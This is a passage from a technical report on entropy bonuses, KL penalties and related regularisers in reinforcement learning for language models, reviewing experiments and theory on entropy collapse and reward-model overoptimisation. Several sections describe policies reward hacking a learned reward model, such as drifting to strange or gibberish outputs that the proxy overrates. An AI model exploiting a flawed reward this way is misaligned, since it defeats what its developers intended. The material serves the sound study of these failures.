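Çağatan and Akgün used the length-normalised version in the most direct comparison of entropy and KL in online RLHF. They trained Pythia models with 1 and 2.8 billion parameters, from an openly available research family released in 2023. The task was TL;DR, which involves summarising a Reddit post in at most 53 tokens. They used RLOO for about one pass through the data and tried entropy coefficients of 0.01, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The standard KL run had β = 0.05. GPT-4o-mini then compared each model's summaries with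 the dataset's reference summaries, and the win rate is the share of comparisons the model won.

| Model | Added term | Learning rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | KL penalty | 10⁻⁶ | Win rate of about 50–55% when well tuned |
| 1B | Entropy bonus | 10⁻⁶ | Overoptimised at every coefficient |
| 1B | Entropy bonus | 10⁻⁷ | Reasonably strong, but about 50% even at b = 0 |
| 2.8B | KL penalty | 10⁻⁶ | Strong |
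| 2.8B | Entropy bonus | 10⁻⁷ and 5×10⁻⁸ | All overoptimised, and none beat the starting model |

The starting model, which had only supervised fine-tuning, won 30–35% of comparisons. At the lower learning rate, the 1B runs with an entropy bonus did better than this, but the run with a coefficient of zero did about as well as they did. The small learning rate, rather than the bonus, probably kept those runs from going wrong.

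At 2.8B, overoptimisation occurred even with a learning rate one-twentieth of the KL run's and the same number of steps.

The paper presents its results as a contrast between offline training, where SimPO works without a reference model, and online training, where entropy regularisation fails. Its offline runs make that contrast less clear. On the same task, SimPO also overoptimised the 1B model at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, whatever the margin, but worked well at 2×10⁻⁷, so the learning rate mattered in both settings at 1B.

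The experiments have other limits. As in the offline runs, each configuration had only one random seed, so luck may explain some of the difference between any two runs. The models are small and old, and summaries of 53 tokens are much shorter than most chatbot replies. The evaluation also used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, so the judge's scores couldn't reflect varied output, the benefit people usually want from entropy. The study is still good evidence that an entropy bonus didn't prevent reward hacking in these experiments.

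### How far and how fast the policies moved

Çağatan and Akgün tracked two divergences during training, one of them from the policy to the reference model. In a well-tuned KL run, this divergence rose early and then grew very slowly. In the entropy runs, it grew almost linearly. The 1B and 2.8B entropy runs ended with nearly the same divergence, but only the 2.8B model collapsed, so a KL value that is safe for one model may be unsafe for another.

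The second divergence compared each policy with the one just before it. It stayed stable in the KL runs, even when a badly chosen β led to overoptimisation. In the entropy runs it grew during training despite their much lower learning rates, even in runs that ended with good win rates.

Loose clipping in the update rule may have caused the large steps. RLOO used PPO's clipped loss here, which stops rewarding a change in a token's probability once the ratio of new to old probability leaves the range 1 ± ε. In tests on the 2.8B model at a learning rate of 5×10⁻⁸, the models still overoptimised when ε was reduced from 0.2 to as little as 0.0001.

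This control is weaker than it seems, because clipping isn't a hard limit. The first update on each batch starts from a ratio of 1, where nothing is clipped, and the optimiser's momentum can keep moving the weights after the gradient vanishes. Çağatan and Akgün don't settle on a cause, but suggest that both the objective and the algorithm contribute.

### What the reference model adds

They argue that the difference arises because a KL penalty lowers the effective reward of responses outside the reference model's distribution, and lowers it more as the policy drifts. An entropy bonus has no such safeguard and gives more reward to improbable text. This explanation is broadly right, but the two terms have more in common than it suggests.

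Suppose the reward model overrates a strange summary. The reference model gives this summary a probability of e⁻⁶⁰, compared with e⁻⁴⁰ for an ordinary one, and the policy starts with the same probabilities. If training raises the strange summary's probability to e⁻⁵, its KL penalty with β = 0.05 rises from 0 to 0.05 × 55, or 2.75. With an entropy bonus of the same weight and no length division, its bonus falls from 3 to 0.25, which is also a change of 2.75. Both shaped rewards contain −0.05 log π, so they fall by the same amount when a single response becomes common.

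The KL penalty and the entropy bonus differ because only the KL penalty includes log π_ref. At the start of training, the KL penalty is zero for both summaries, but the entropy bonus is 3 for the strange one and 2 for the ordinary one, so it favors the strange one by 1.

The missing term matters even more when the reward model overrates many strange responses. Suppose there are e²⁰ of them, each as improbable as the first, and the policy spreads its probability evenly over them. Each then has a probability of e⁻²⁰ under the policy. The KL penalty is 0.05 × 40, or 2 units, while the entropy bonus adds 1 unit even though the policy writes only strange summaries.

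The experiment gave the two terms different weights, however. The KL penalty multiplied log π by 0.05, while the entropy bonus multiplied it by b/|y|. For a 53-token summary, b/|y| is between 0.0002 and 0.0094, which is 5 to 265 times smaller than the KL weight. Even with the largest b, the entropy bonus had a smaller weight than the KL penalty for every summary longer than 10 tokens. This gap could explain part of the difference in stability.

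Matching the weights would not have made the entropy bonus work. By the earlier counting argument, an entropy weight of 0.05 per nat would add about 27 units of reward for 50 tokens of uniform noise. Without a reference model, a bonus strong enough to keep the policy from concentrating also rewards gibberish.

Çağatan and Akgün cite the entropy curves as evidence that entropy makes reward hacking worse. The entropy bonus increased during runs that overoptimised, and fell and then settled during runs that went well. But this is a correlation, and the causation could run the other way, because a policy that no longer produces ordinary language may become uncertain about the next token. The near-equal result at b = 0 in the 1B runs also suggests that the bonus had little effect.

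A better test is to reverse the sign of the entropy bonus. The minimum-entropy runs used a shaped reward of r + (b/|y|) log π(y), which rewards probable text. On the 1B model, at the learning rate of 10⁻⁶ where every entropy bonus had failed, coefficients of 0.05 and 0.1 gave stable training, and 0.05 achieved a win rate competitive with KL. A coefficient of 0.01 was too weak to restrain the policy, and values of 0.2 or more stalled its improvement.

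The method didn't transfer to the 2.8B model, where no coefficient gave a stable improvement at either learning rate. The pattern was also reversed. Coefficients below 0.05 stalled learning, and those of 0.1 or more eventually led to overoptimisation.

The formula partly explains this. When training starts, π equals π_ref, so rewarding log π is the same as rewarding text to which the reference model assigns high probability. As the policy changes, the term instead rewards text that the current policy makes probable. Once a reward hack becomes common, the minimum-entropy term therefore reinforces it. A large coefficient could keep a policy producing good text in one run and bad text in another.

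### Overoptimisation under a KL penalty

A KL penalty doesn't guarantee safety either. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements of the problem. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's preference labels, and then optimised GPT-3-style policies against the proxies.

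The gold score first rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the curve for reinforcement learning was close to

R(d) = d(c₁ − c₂ log d),

where c₁ and c₂ depend on the reward model and its data. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d = exp(c₁/c₂ − 1). The location is very sensitive to the quality of the reward model. If c₁/c₂ is 3, the gold score peaks at a divergence of about 55 nats, and if c₂ is a quarter smaller, it peaks at about 403. Larger proxy models had a smaller c₂, and more preference data also gave better gold scores.

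Random error in the proxy would slow the rise in the gold score but not reverse it. If the proxy is the gold score plus independent noise, and both the gold score and the noise are normally distributed, selecting for a high proxy score still raises the gold score on average. With equal variances, the gold score rises half as much as the proxy score. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the decline mainly to responses outside the reward model's training data, where features that used to indicate quality no longer do. For example, a reward model that has learned to give longer answers higher scores keeps doing so long after the extra length stops helping.

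They also varied the KL penalty, using a policy and a proxy with 1.2 billion parameters each. A larger penalty increased the proxy score at a given divergence, but the gold score depended only on the divergence. The penalty therefore had the same effect on true quality as stopping the run early. They warn that this finding could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, and PPO's own limit on the size of each step may have had some of the same effect as the penalty.

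If the finding holds, the KL penalty is useful mainly because it slows the policy down near the peak. The developer still has to find the peak, and cannot find it from the learned reward, which continues to rise past it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends checking the policy with held-out human judgements, adversarial prompts, safety tests and calibration checks.

Gao and colleagues found that policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence, unlike the Pythia models of 1 and 2.8 billion. They caution against using KL to compare optimisation methods, because picking the best of 1,000 samples moves the distribution by only about 6 nats, whereas reinforcement learning needs a much larger divergence for a similar gain.

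*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later extended the law to offline methods. It measured true quality by GPT-4 win rate and found that the same formula fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. Correcting the objective for length changed the trade-off between divergence and win rate but didn't eliminate overoptimisation, and may have made it worse.

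### When the reward error has a heavy tail

The KL penalty can fail when the learned reward has rare, enormous errors. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the learned reward as the true value of a response plus an error. They prove that if the learned reward has a heavy tail under the reference model, meaning that the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential, then some policies achieve an arbitrarily high average reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence. When the error alone causes the heavy tail, these policies are no more useful than the reference model.

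The construction takes a high threshold t and raises the total probability of all responses with reward above t to 10/t. These responses then contribute at least 10 units to the average reward, whatever the value of t. The table compares the resulting KL divergence from the reference model for a heavy tail, where the reference model's responses have reward above t with probability t⁻³, and for a light tail, where that probability is e⁻ᵗ.

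| Threshold t | Probability raised to | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail | Order-2 Rényi divergence, heavy tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 nats | 9.7 nats | 9.2 nats |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats | 11.5 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 nats | 10.0 nats | 18.4 nats |

With the light tail, gaining the extra reward requires a KL divergence of about 10 nats. With the heavy tail, the required KL approaches zero as t grows, so for any positive β the extra reward exceeds the KL penalty once t is large enough. KL averages the logarithm of the probability ratio over the policy's own outputs, so outputs with a huge ratio add little if the policy produces them rarely enough.

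Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, the true value of the optimal policy grows without limit as β approaches zero. Independence is a strong assumption, though, and they show that a natural weaker one isn't enough. In their counterexample, the error averages zero at every level of true value but varies only among mediocre responses. Extreme optimisation then selects mediocre responses whose errors inflate their reward, and the average true value returns to where it started.

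Their measurements suggest that current practice has so far avoided the heavy-tailed case. They examined two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. Starling's scores looked approximately normal on 16,000 sequences from a Llama chat model, but were more ambiguous on 30,000 random token sequences. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. A policy that used the best of these 1% of the time would diverge from the chat model by 13.35 nats and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. The search covered a tiny part of the possible text, so it can't rule out worse cases.

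The theorem also doesn't show that training will find the catastrophic policies. Kwa and colleagues consider it more likely that reward and divergence will both grow, and point out that a bounded reward prevents the failure. Clipping the reward is a problem where extreme outcomes are real, as in a trading agent that should care about very large losses. Open reward models seem to have light tails and still allow overoptimisation, so Kwa and colleagues suspect that the independence assumption fails in practice because responses with large errors also tend to be bad. They conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF works as well as it does.

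A different divergence closes the loophole. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, propose a penalty based on Rényi divergence, a family that includes KL as a limiting case. The order-2 version is the logarithm of the average probability ratio, where KL is the average of the logarithm:

D₂(π‖π_ref) = log E_π[π(y)/π_ref(y)]

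Enormous ratios now dominate the average even when they are rare, so in the table the cost rises with t. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality turns this into a limit on the reward:

E_π[r]² ≤ exp(D₂(π‖π_ref))·E_ref[r²]

If the average squared reward under the reference model is finite, a small D₂ bounds the policy's average reward. Zhang, Li and colleagues prove bounds for tails that shrink like exp(−t^θ), including the heavy-tailed cases with θ below 1. In experiments with artificially heavy-tailed rewards and with unusual token sequences used to attack the reward model, they report that higher-order Rényi penalties kept the learned reward closer to the gold reward than KL did. The bounds cover only the learned reward, so a policy can satisfy them while true quality declines.

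Developers can also correct the reward model instead of adjusting the penalty. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) fine-tunes a reward model to avoid overrating responses unlike those in its training data. With the ordinary reward model, a policy trained with a KL penalty performed much better than one trained without it. With the pessimistic reward model, the unpenalised policy did better. The need for a KL penalty therefore depends partly on how the reward model scores unfamiliar responses, so a developer who changes the reward model should test the penalty again.

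## Adding a fixed entropy bonus when answers can be checked

When a program checks the answers, there is no learned reward model to exploit, so developers have less need for a KL penalty. Many RLVR recipes set its coefficient, β, to zero. If they also leave out an entropy bonus, nothing in the objective rewards randomness, and the policy usually loses most of its entropy early in training.

The usual algorithm is GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a close relative of RLOO. It samples a group of responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result is the advantage A, which sets the size and direction of the update for every token in the response. If two of eight answers are right, the right ones get an advantage of about 1.73 and the wrong ones about −0.58. If all eight are right or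 all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

### Why entropy falls

In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 11 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and programming, without an entropy bonus or a KL penalty. In runs of 2,400 gradient steps, the first 200 accounted on average for 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the improvement in scores.

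Their explanation starts from the derivative of entropy with respect to one token's logit:

∂H/∂z_a = −π(a)·(log π(a) + H)

Since H is the average of −log π, the bracket measures how far the token's log probability lies above the average. If an update changes each logit by Δz_a, adding up the effects gives, to first order,

ΔH ≈ −Cov(log π(a), Δz_a),

where the covariance is over tokens drawn from the policy. Entropy therefore falls when training raises the logits of tokens that were already probable. Under the ordinary policy gradient, Δz_a = η·π(a)·A(a), where η is the learning rate. Under the natural policy gradient, a variant that corrects for the shape of the softmax, Δz_a = η·A(a).

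Suppose a position has two possible tokens, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. If the more likely token is better, with advantages of 0.1 and −0.4 respectively, a natural gradient step lowers entropy by about 0.11η. If the less likely token is better, with advantages of −0.1 and 0.4, entropy rises by the same amount. A competent base model usually gives higher probability to better continuations, so the covariance between log-probability and advantage is usually positive. Cui and colleagues found higher covariances on easier prompts, as this account predicts.

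*On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) sets out a rule for single tokens that follows from the same derivative. Raising one token's logit increases entropy if the token's probability is below exp(−H) and decreases entropy if the probability is higher. In the example, H is 0.5 nats, so the threshold is about 0.61.

The derivation assumes that every token at every prefix has its own adjustable logit, but a real network shares its weights across all prefixes. Cui and colleagues tested the result by training Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, treating each whole response as one action. The covariance and the fall in entropy followed similar curves, and the covariance stayed positive throughout.

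Later tests give conflicting results on how well the formula works. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found only weak correlations between the covariance and the change in entropy. It suggests that the theory assumes plain gradient descent, while practical optimisers change the logits differently. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) compared successive checkpoints in 11 runs and found that the approximation predicted the direction of the change in 42 of 44 cases, and its size with a median error of 12.7%. Comparing checkpoints may average out noise that hides the relationship at single steps. The 11 runs exclude failed runs, so the test doesn't show whether the formula holds when training breaks down.

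How fast entropy falls depends on more than the model. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) found that taking more gradient steps on each batch made the policy converge faster and lowered its test scores. Switching the training dataset also greatly changed the entropy curve.

### Predicting the score from entropy

Cui and colleagues also found that one curve fitted the scores in all their runs:

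R = −a·exp(H) + b

R is the validation score, H is the average entropy per token, and a and b are constants fitted to the model and data. At zero entropy the score reaches a ceiling of b − a. For the Qwen2.5 models, a curve fitted to the first 36 training steps predicted the next 200 with an average error of 0.9 percentage points in mathematics and 1.2 in programming. The algorithms GRPO, RLOO and PRIME gave the same curve for Qwen2.5-7B. Both a and b changed smoothly with the logarithm of model size.

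The curve is useful for deciding early whether a run is worth continuing, but it doesn't show that a policy must give up entropy to improve. According to verl's *Recipe* (2025), documentation for an open-source training library, Cui and colleagues' own remedy, KL-Cov, kept entropy more than ten times higher than the baseline's plateau and scored better. The ceiling therefore applies to runs that do nothing to maintain entropy.

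Tan and Hong derive the same exponential form, but only when the final policy is always right and the learning rate decays exponentially on a particular schedule. Cui and colleagues also acknowledge that other groups, using different models or data from other policies, have seen different entropy patterns.

### Convergence to a single answer

When a checker gives every correct response a reward of 1, any distribution over correct responses is optimal. The proof in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) shows this, with single-response policies as extreme cases, although the proposition it supports states that the optimal policy puts all its probability on a single correct response. If training ends with a policy that gives only one response, the cause must therefore be the updates rather than the reward.

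Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, analyse the updates in a simple model. The policy chooses among K good answers, which each earn 1, and one bad answer, which earns 0. Each answer has its own logit, the step size η is sufficiently small, and there is no KL penalty. Their theorem says that the largest probability among the good answers then converges to 1, with probability one:

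max_i p_i → 1

It covers GRPO and also REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient method, which weights each sampled response by its reward.

With GRPO, this happens because every correct response gets the same advantage, so an answer that appears more often is reinforced more. Suppose a group contains seven correct responses and one wrong one, and that 70% of the policy's correct responses give answer A and 30% give answer B. On average, A appears 4.9 times and B 2.1 times, so A's logit rises more than twice as much, which makes A more common in the next group.

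The published proof has a gap, however. It shows that exp(u) averages more than 1, where u is the change in the leading answer's log odds against another answer, and then assumes that exp(−u) must average less than 1, but both averages can exceed 1. The conclusion still looks right for GRPO, where each update favours the leading answer on average. For REINFORCE, once the bad answer has almost disappeared, the log odds between two good answers follow a random walk with no drift. The policy spends longer and longer near one answer or the other, but it can still cross back, so it doesn't collapse permanently.

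The theorem also can't be used to predict when the pressure towards one answer will bring a particular model to it. It gives no rate, and it treats each response's logit as separate, which leaves out how a network generalises between similar responses.

Training can favor a response that is not the best one. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) constructs a problem with a best response, a slightly worse one that starts out twice as likely, and at least 1/ε worthless ones. As REINFORCE moves probability away from the worthless responses, the second-best response becomes even more likely relative to the best. The best response's probability falls to the order of exp(−1/(4√ε)), but expected reward rises throughout this phase, so the reward curve doesn't reveal the problem. At ε = 0.0001, that probability is on the order of e⁻²⁵, so the policy would almost never sample the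 best response again.

A KL penalty changes the policy that training ends with. Dang and colleagues prove that if REINFORCE with a KL penalty converges, the good answers keep their relative probabilities from the starting model, as they do at the exact optimum, so training does not restore variety that the starting model had already lost. They therefore average the weights of an early and a late checkpoint from supervised fine-tuning and start reinforcement learning from the result. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, averaging made a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model 5–7% better when a reward model or a majority vote chose among several attempts. Reinforcement learning from the averaged model also reached higher accuracy with less data.

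### Why a constant bonus is hard to set

The usual entropy bonus adds the average token entropy, multiplied by a fixed coefficient c, to the objective as a separate loss term. *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models* tested this with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Entropy exploded at step 40 when c was 0.005, but did not explode when c was 0.001.

The paper's explanation begins with the size of the vocabulary. If the policy gives one token a probability of 99.9% and a single alternative the other 0.1%, the entropy is 0.008 nats. Spreading the same 0.1% evenly over 150,000 tokens raises the entropy to about 0.020 nats, so the bonus is two and a half times as large even though nearly all of those tokens are useless. Long responses make the problem worse through the chain reaction of uncertainty described earlier.

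*On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* gives a theory of the same problem. It first proves that the size of the reward gradient is at most twice the policy's entropy, which explains why learning stalls after a collapse. It then considers a policy whose gradient on the entropy-regularised objective is at most ε. In this report's notation, with L for the maximum length, V for the vocabulary size and N* for the number of optimal responses, the reward this policy loses on a prompt is at most

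ε²/(2αC) + α·(L log V − log N*),

where C depends on the policy. The first term is the benefit of the bonus. Without it, the corresponding bound shrinks only in proportion to ε. The second term is the cost, which grows with length and vocabulary and falls when more responses are optimal. Lowering α reduces the cost but increases the first term.

The amount of reward lost to the entropy bonus depends on how the code weights the two parts of the objective. For responses of L = 1,000 tokens and a vocabulary of V = 100,000, L log V is about 11,500 nats. If c = 0.005 multiplies the average token entropy and the reward counts in full, α is 0.000005 and the loss is at most 0.06. If the code also divides the reward term by length, α is 0.005 and the loss is at most 58, while the reward for a right answer is only 1.

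In the first case, a policy that outputs pure noise would score worse than one that solves more than 6% of its problems, so the optimum can't explain an entropy explosion. The course of training might, because when every response in a group gets the same reward, the advantages are all zero and only the entropy bonus moves the policy on that prompt.

A simulated task with 100,000 possible actions supports the theory's claim about rare good tokens. The entropy bonus improved results when 10 or 15 actions were optimal, but not when 5 or fewer were.

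A coefficient that works at first may also stop working. In a GRPO run with a constant coefficient, the same paper found that entropy was stable early on but fluctuated wildly after step 200, while performance levelled off. Even without such failures, the benefit can be small. *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models* found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was 44.5% with an ordinary bonus and 44.2% with Dr.GRPO, a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

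### Restricting the bonus to plausible tokens

Both papers respond by leaving unlikely tokens out of the entropy calculation. AEnt, the method in *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms*, keeps only the most probable tokens at each position, rescales their probabilities to sum to one and computes the entropy of the result:

H̃ = −Σ_(a in top set) π̃(a) log π̃(a)

The discarded tokens' logits don't appear in this formula, so the bonus no longer rewards moving probability into the tail. In the simulated task, the restricted bonus helped even when the ordinary one didn't. The paper reports that AEnt consistently outperformed its baselines on several mathematics benchmarks, with models including Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. But AEnt also changes its coefficient during training, so those results don't measure the effect of the restriction alone.

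SIREN, the method in *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models*, also restricts the positions. At each position it keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a threshold p. It then applies the bonus only at the positions with the highest remaining entropy, which often hold words such as "To" or "Then" that begin a reasoning step. Finally, it replaces the bonus with a penalty for moving away from the initial entropy H₀, measured in the same restricted way:

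loss = c·(H̄ − H₀)²

The gradient of this penalty acts like an entropy bonus with weight 2c·(H₀ − H̄). The weight is positive when entropy is below the target, zero at the target and negative above it, so a fixed c can counteract both entropy collapse and entropy explosion.

On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, SIREN reached the following averages over the five benchmarks. A majority vote takes the most common answer from 8 or 32 sampled solutions.

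| Method | Single-answer accuracy | Majority-vote accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Dr.GRPO | 44.2% | 48.7% |
| Ordinary entropy bonus | 44.5% | 49.2% |
| KL-Cov | 44.5% | 49.5% |
| SIREN | 46.1% | 54.6% |

The gain is much larger for voting than for single answers, as expected from a method that preserves variety. But part of the gain comes from small tests. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, SIREN scored 43.3% with voting and the ordinary bonus scored 33.3%, a difference of three problems.

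### Limiting the updates that remove entropy

Cui and colleagues' methods leave the objective alone and limit the updates that lower entropy most. They score each token by the product of two deviations from the batch average, one for its log probability and one for its advantage. A high score can mean a common token with a high advantage, but also a rare token with a low one. Clip-Cov randomly selects some of the high-scoring tokens and removes them from the gradient. KL-Cov keeps them but penalises changes in their probability. *Two is better than one* (2026) writes the loss for the selected tokens as

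loss = −ρA + β_cov·|log π − log π_old|,

where π_old is the policy that generated the batch and ρ is the ratio of the new probability to the old one. The other tokens keep the usual clipped GRPO loss. That paper selects the top 2% of tokens, while *HEALing Entropy Collapse* (2026) lists 0.02%, so developers should test this setting before copying it.

*Not All Entropy Is Equal* offers some evidence for targeting so few tokens. The highest-scoring 1% of tokens accounted for 70–99% of the positive covariance in failed responses, but only 5–18% in successful ones. For one algorithm, ties made the selected group far larger than 1%. Selecting so few tokens may therefore miss most of the entropy loss from successful responses.

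Clip-Higher, from a GRPO variant called DAPO, raises the upper clipping limit, typically from 1.2 to 1.28, and leaves the lower one at 0.8. Standard clipping stops rewarding an increase in a token's probability once the ratio of its new to old probability exceeds 1.2. A token with a probability of 0.9 can never reach that limit, because its ratio can't exceed 1.11, but a token at 0.01 reaches it at 0.012. The standard limit therefore restricts only the less probable tokens, which are the ones that could increase entropy.

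The verl documentation compares the three methods on seven benchmarks. The averages below are plain means of each method's seven scores, and they differ from the averages printed in the documentation by up to 1.3 points.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B, average | Qwen2.5-32B, average | 32B on AIME 2024 | 32B on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 39.1 | 45.2 | 21.8 | 84.2 |
| Clip-Higher | 39.8 | 46.5 | 35.6 | 77.2 |
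| Clip-Cov | 41.7 | 50.6 | 32.3 | 87.0 |
| KL-Cov | 41.1 | 51.6 | 36.8 | 84.6 |

KL-Cov beat GRPO by 2.0 points on the smaller model and 6.4 on the larger. According to the documentation, both covariance methods improve results on every benchmark, but Clip-Cov scored below GRPO on the AMC competition problems at both sizes. In SIREN's comparison, which used a different 7B model, KL-Cov gained only 0.3 points in single-answer accuracy and Clip-Cov lost 1.2. The large gains on the 32B model are encouraging, but the evidence for smaller models is weak.

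### From collapse to explosion

Preventing entropy collapse can make entropy rise too much instead. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantile Advantage Estimation*, trained Qwen3-8B-Base with DAPO and Clip-Higher. Entropy rose sharply between steps 10 and 80, then stayed high and unstable after step 100 while the score levelled off. Lowering Clip-Higher's upper limit from the usual 1.28 didn't solve this, and the late plateau remained. On AIME 2024, the model scored 32.3% at a limit of 1.20, 34.9% at 1.22 and 40.6% at 1.26, the last of which is close to the 39.7% implied for 1.28.

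Most of the rise in entropy came from responses with negative advantages, and Wu, Huang and colleagues blame the baseline that makes them negative. In GRPO and DAPO the baseline is the group's average reward. For a response-level baseline b, the covariance formula gives

ΔH ≈ −η·Cov(log π, π·r) + η·b·Cov(log π, π).

The last covariance is positive unless the policy is uniform, so a higher baseline raises entropy. It puts stronger penalties on the responses the policy already writes, which moves probability to other responses.

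The method replaces the average with a quantile as the baseline, controlled by a number K. If the share of correct responses is 1 − K or less, the baseline is 0, and otherwise it is 1. With K = 0.4 and two correct responses out of eight, the two correct ones get positive advantages and the six wrong ones get zero. With seven correct out of eight, only the wrong one gets a nonzero advantage, which is negative. In a typical tuned run, about 80% of responses have no effect on the policy.

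The paper proves that, among all baselines from 0 to 1, this choice gives the lowest change in entropy on hard prompts and the highest on easy ones. It calls this "two-sided entropy safety", but the proof only compares baselines over a single small step. The guarantee doesn't keep entropy within a fixed range, and a dataset of mostly hard prompts could still drive entropy down.

The quantile baseline improved single-attempt accuracy on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023 for Qwen3 base models with 8, 14 and 30 billion parameters. The chance of at least one success in 16 attempts stayed about the same. The method therefore seems to make the model more reliable on problems it could already solve, with little evidence that it helps the model solve new ones.

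*Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also traces the problem to the algorithm. It explains why GRPO's entropy collapses while DAPO and GSPO, another GRPO variant, partly preserve it. To fix this, it proposes REPO, which changes the advantages, and ADAPO, which adjusts the clipping limits during training. They outperformed GRPO and DAPO on AIME and on AppWorld, a test of agents that operate apps. The paper also found that controlling entropy helped models learn one task after another.

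### Fitting the target distribution directly

Instead of correcting updates that drift towards one answer, a developer can write down the distribution the policy should have and train towards it. A suitable loss is the squared difference between the policy's log probability and that of the KL-penalised optimum:

loss = (log Z_φ(x) + log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x) − r(x, y)/β)²

Z_φ is a second learned function, which estimates the normalising constant for each prompt. The loss is zero for every response only when the policy equals the optimum. Dropping log π_ref and replacing β with α gives the pure maximum-entropy version. FlowRL (2025) trains language models on a loss of this kind.

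Suppose two correct answers should each have a probability of one half, but the policy gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The terms inside the square are about 0.59 and −1.61, so training lowers the first answer's probability and raises the second's. GRPO without a penalty would reinforce both in proportion to how often they appear, which would widen the gap.

However, the improvement comes more from the target than from the squared loss. If the responses are fresh samples from the policy, the average gradient of this loss is exactly twice the gradient of KL(π‖π*), so following it is equivalent, on average, to ordinary training with a KL penalty. The two methods differ in noise and in how they behave when the responses come from an older policy or another source. Both have the same optimum, with the limitations described earlier.

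A different approach is to sample from the target and imitate the samples. With a checker, this is simple in principle: draw responses from the reference model, keep the correct ones and minimise

loss = −E_(y from p*)[log π(y | x)],

where p* is the reference model restricted to correct responses. This minimises the forward KL divergence, which penalises the policy heavily for leaving out any response that p* contains.

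*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* compared the two directions in bigram models, which choose each token based only on the previous one and so can't represent p* exactly. The figures are averages over eight random base models.

| Policy | Valid responses | KL(p*‖π) |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, β = 0.02 | 99.6% | 5.86 nats |
| Best fit by forward KL | 43% | 0.95 nats |

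Reinforcement learning produced almost only valid responses, but they came from a narrow part of the target, with an entropy of 0.23 nats. The forward KL fit covered the target much better but was wrong more than half the time. A large language model can represent far more distributions than a bigram model, so the tradeoff should be milder. Where the model can't match the target, the reinforcement learning policy is better for a developer who needs one reliable answer, and the forward KL policy is more useful to one who can check many attempts.

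## Adjusting the coefficient automatically during training

A fixed coefficient gives entropy a constant weight in the objective, but the policy's entropy still depends on the reward scale, the data and the stage of training. With an automatic rule, the developer chooses a target entropy or divergence, and the rule raises or lowers the coefficient until the policy reaches it.

### Deriving the temperature from an entropy floor

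The standard rule comes from robotics. Haarnoja, Ha and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Walk via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, wanted to train a four-legged robot directly on hardware, where a long search for a good temperature could damage it. They extended soft actor-critic (SAC) to solve a constrained problem:

maximise E[r] subject to H(π) ≥ H*,

where H* is the target entropy. Attach a multiplier α ≥ 0 to the constraint:

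L(π, α) = E[r] + α·(H(π) − H*)

For a fixed α, the term αH* does not depend on the policy, so the policy that maximises L is the ordinary maximum-entropy policy π_α, whose temperature is the multiplier α on the entropy floor.

To find the right α, let D(α) be the largest value of L over all policies. If a policy meets the floor, its bonus α·(H(π) − H*) is zero or positive, so D(α) is at least as large as that policy's reward. Every α thus gives an upper limit on the reward that the constraint allows, and the best α gives the lowest limit. A change in α affects D directly and also through the policy, but π_α is already the best policy for that α, so small changes to it have no first-order effect. Only the direct effect remains:

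D′(α) = H(π_α) − H*

Gradient descent on D gives the update

α ← α − η·(H(π_α) − H*),

where η is a step size. If entropy is below the target, the bracket is negative and α rises. If entropy is above the target, α falls, though never below zero.

In an example with the three responses whose rewards are 2, 1 and 0, the target entropy is 0.83 nats, the step size is 1 and α starts at 0.5. The optimal policy at α = 0.5 has an entropy of 0.44 nats, which is 0.39 below the target, so α rises to 0.89. At that value the entropy is 0.78 nats, so α rises to 0.94, and further updates bring it to 1.

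With this approach, the developer doesn't need to know the reward scale. If the developer multiplies every reward by ten, the solution to the constrained problem doesn't change, and the α that enforces the constraint becomes ten times larger. The rule may take longer to find the new α.

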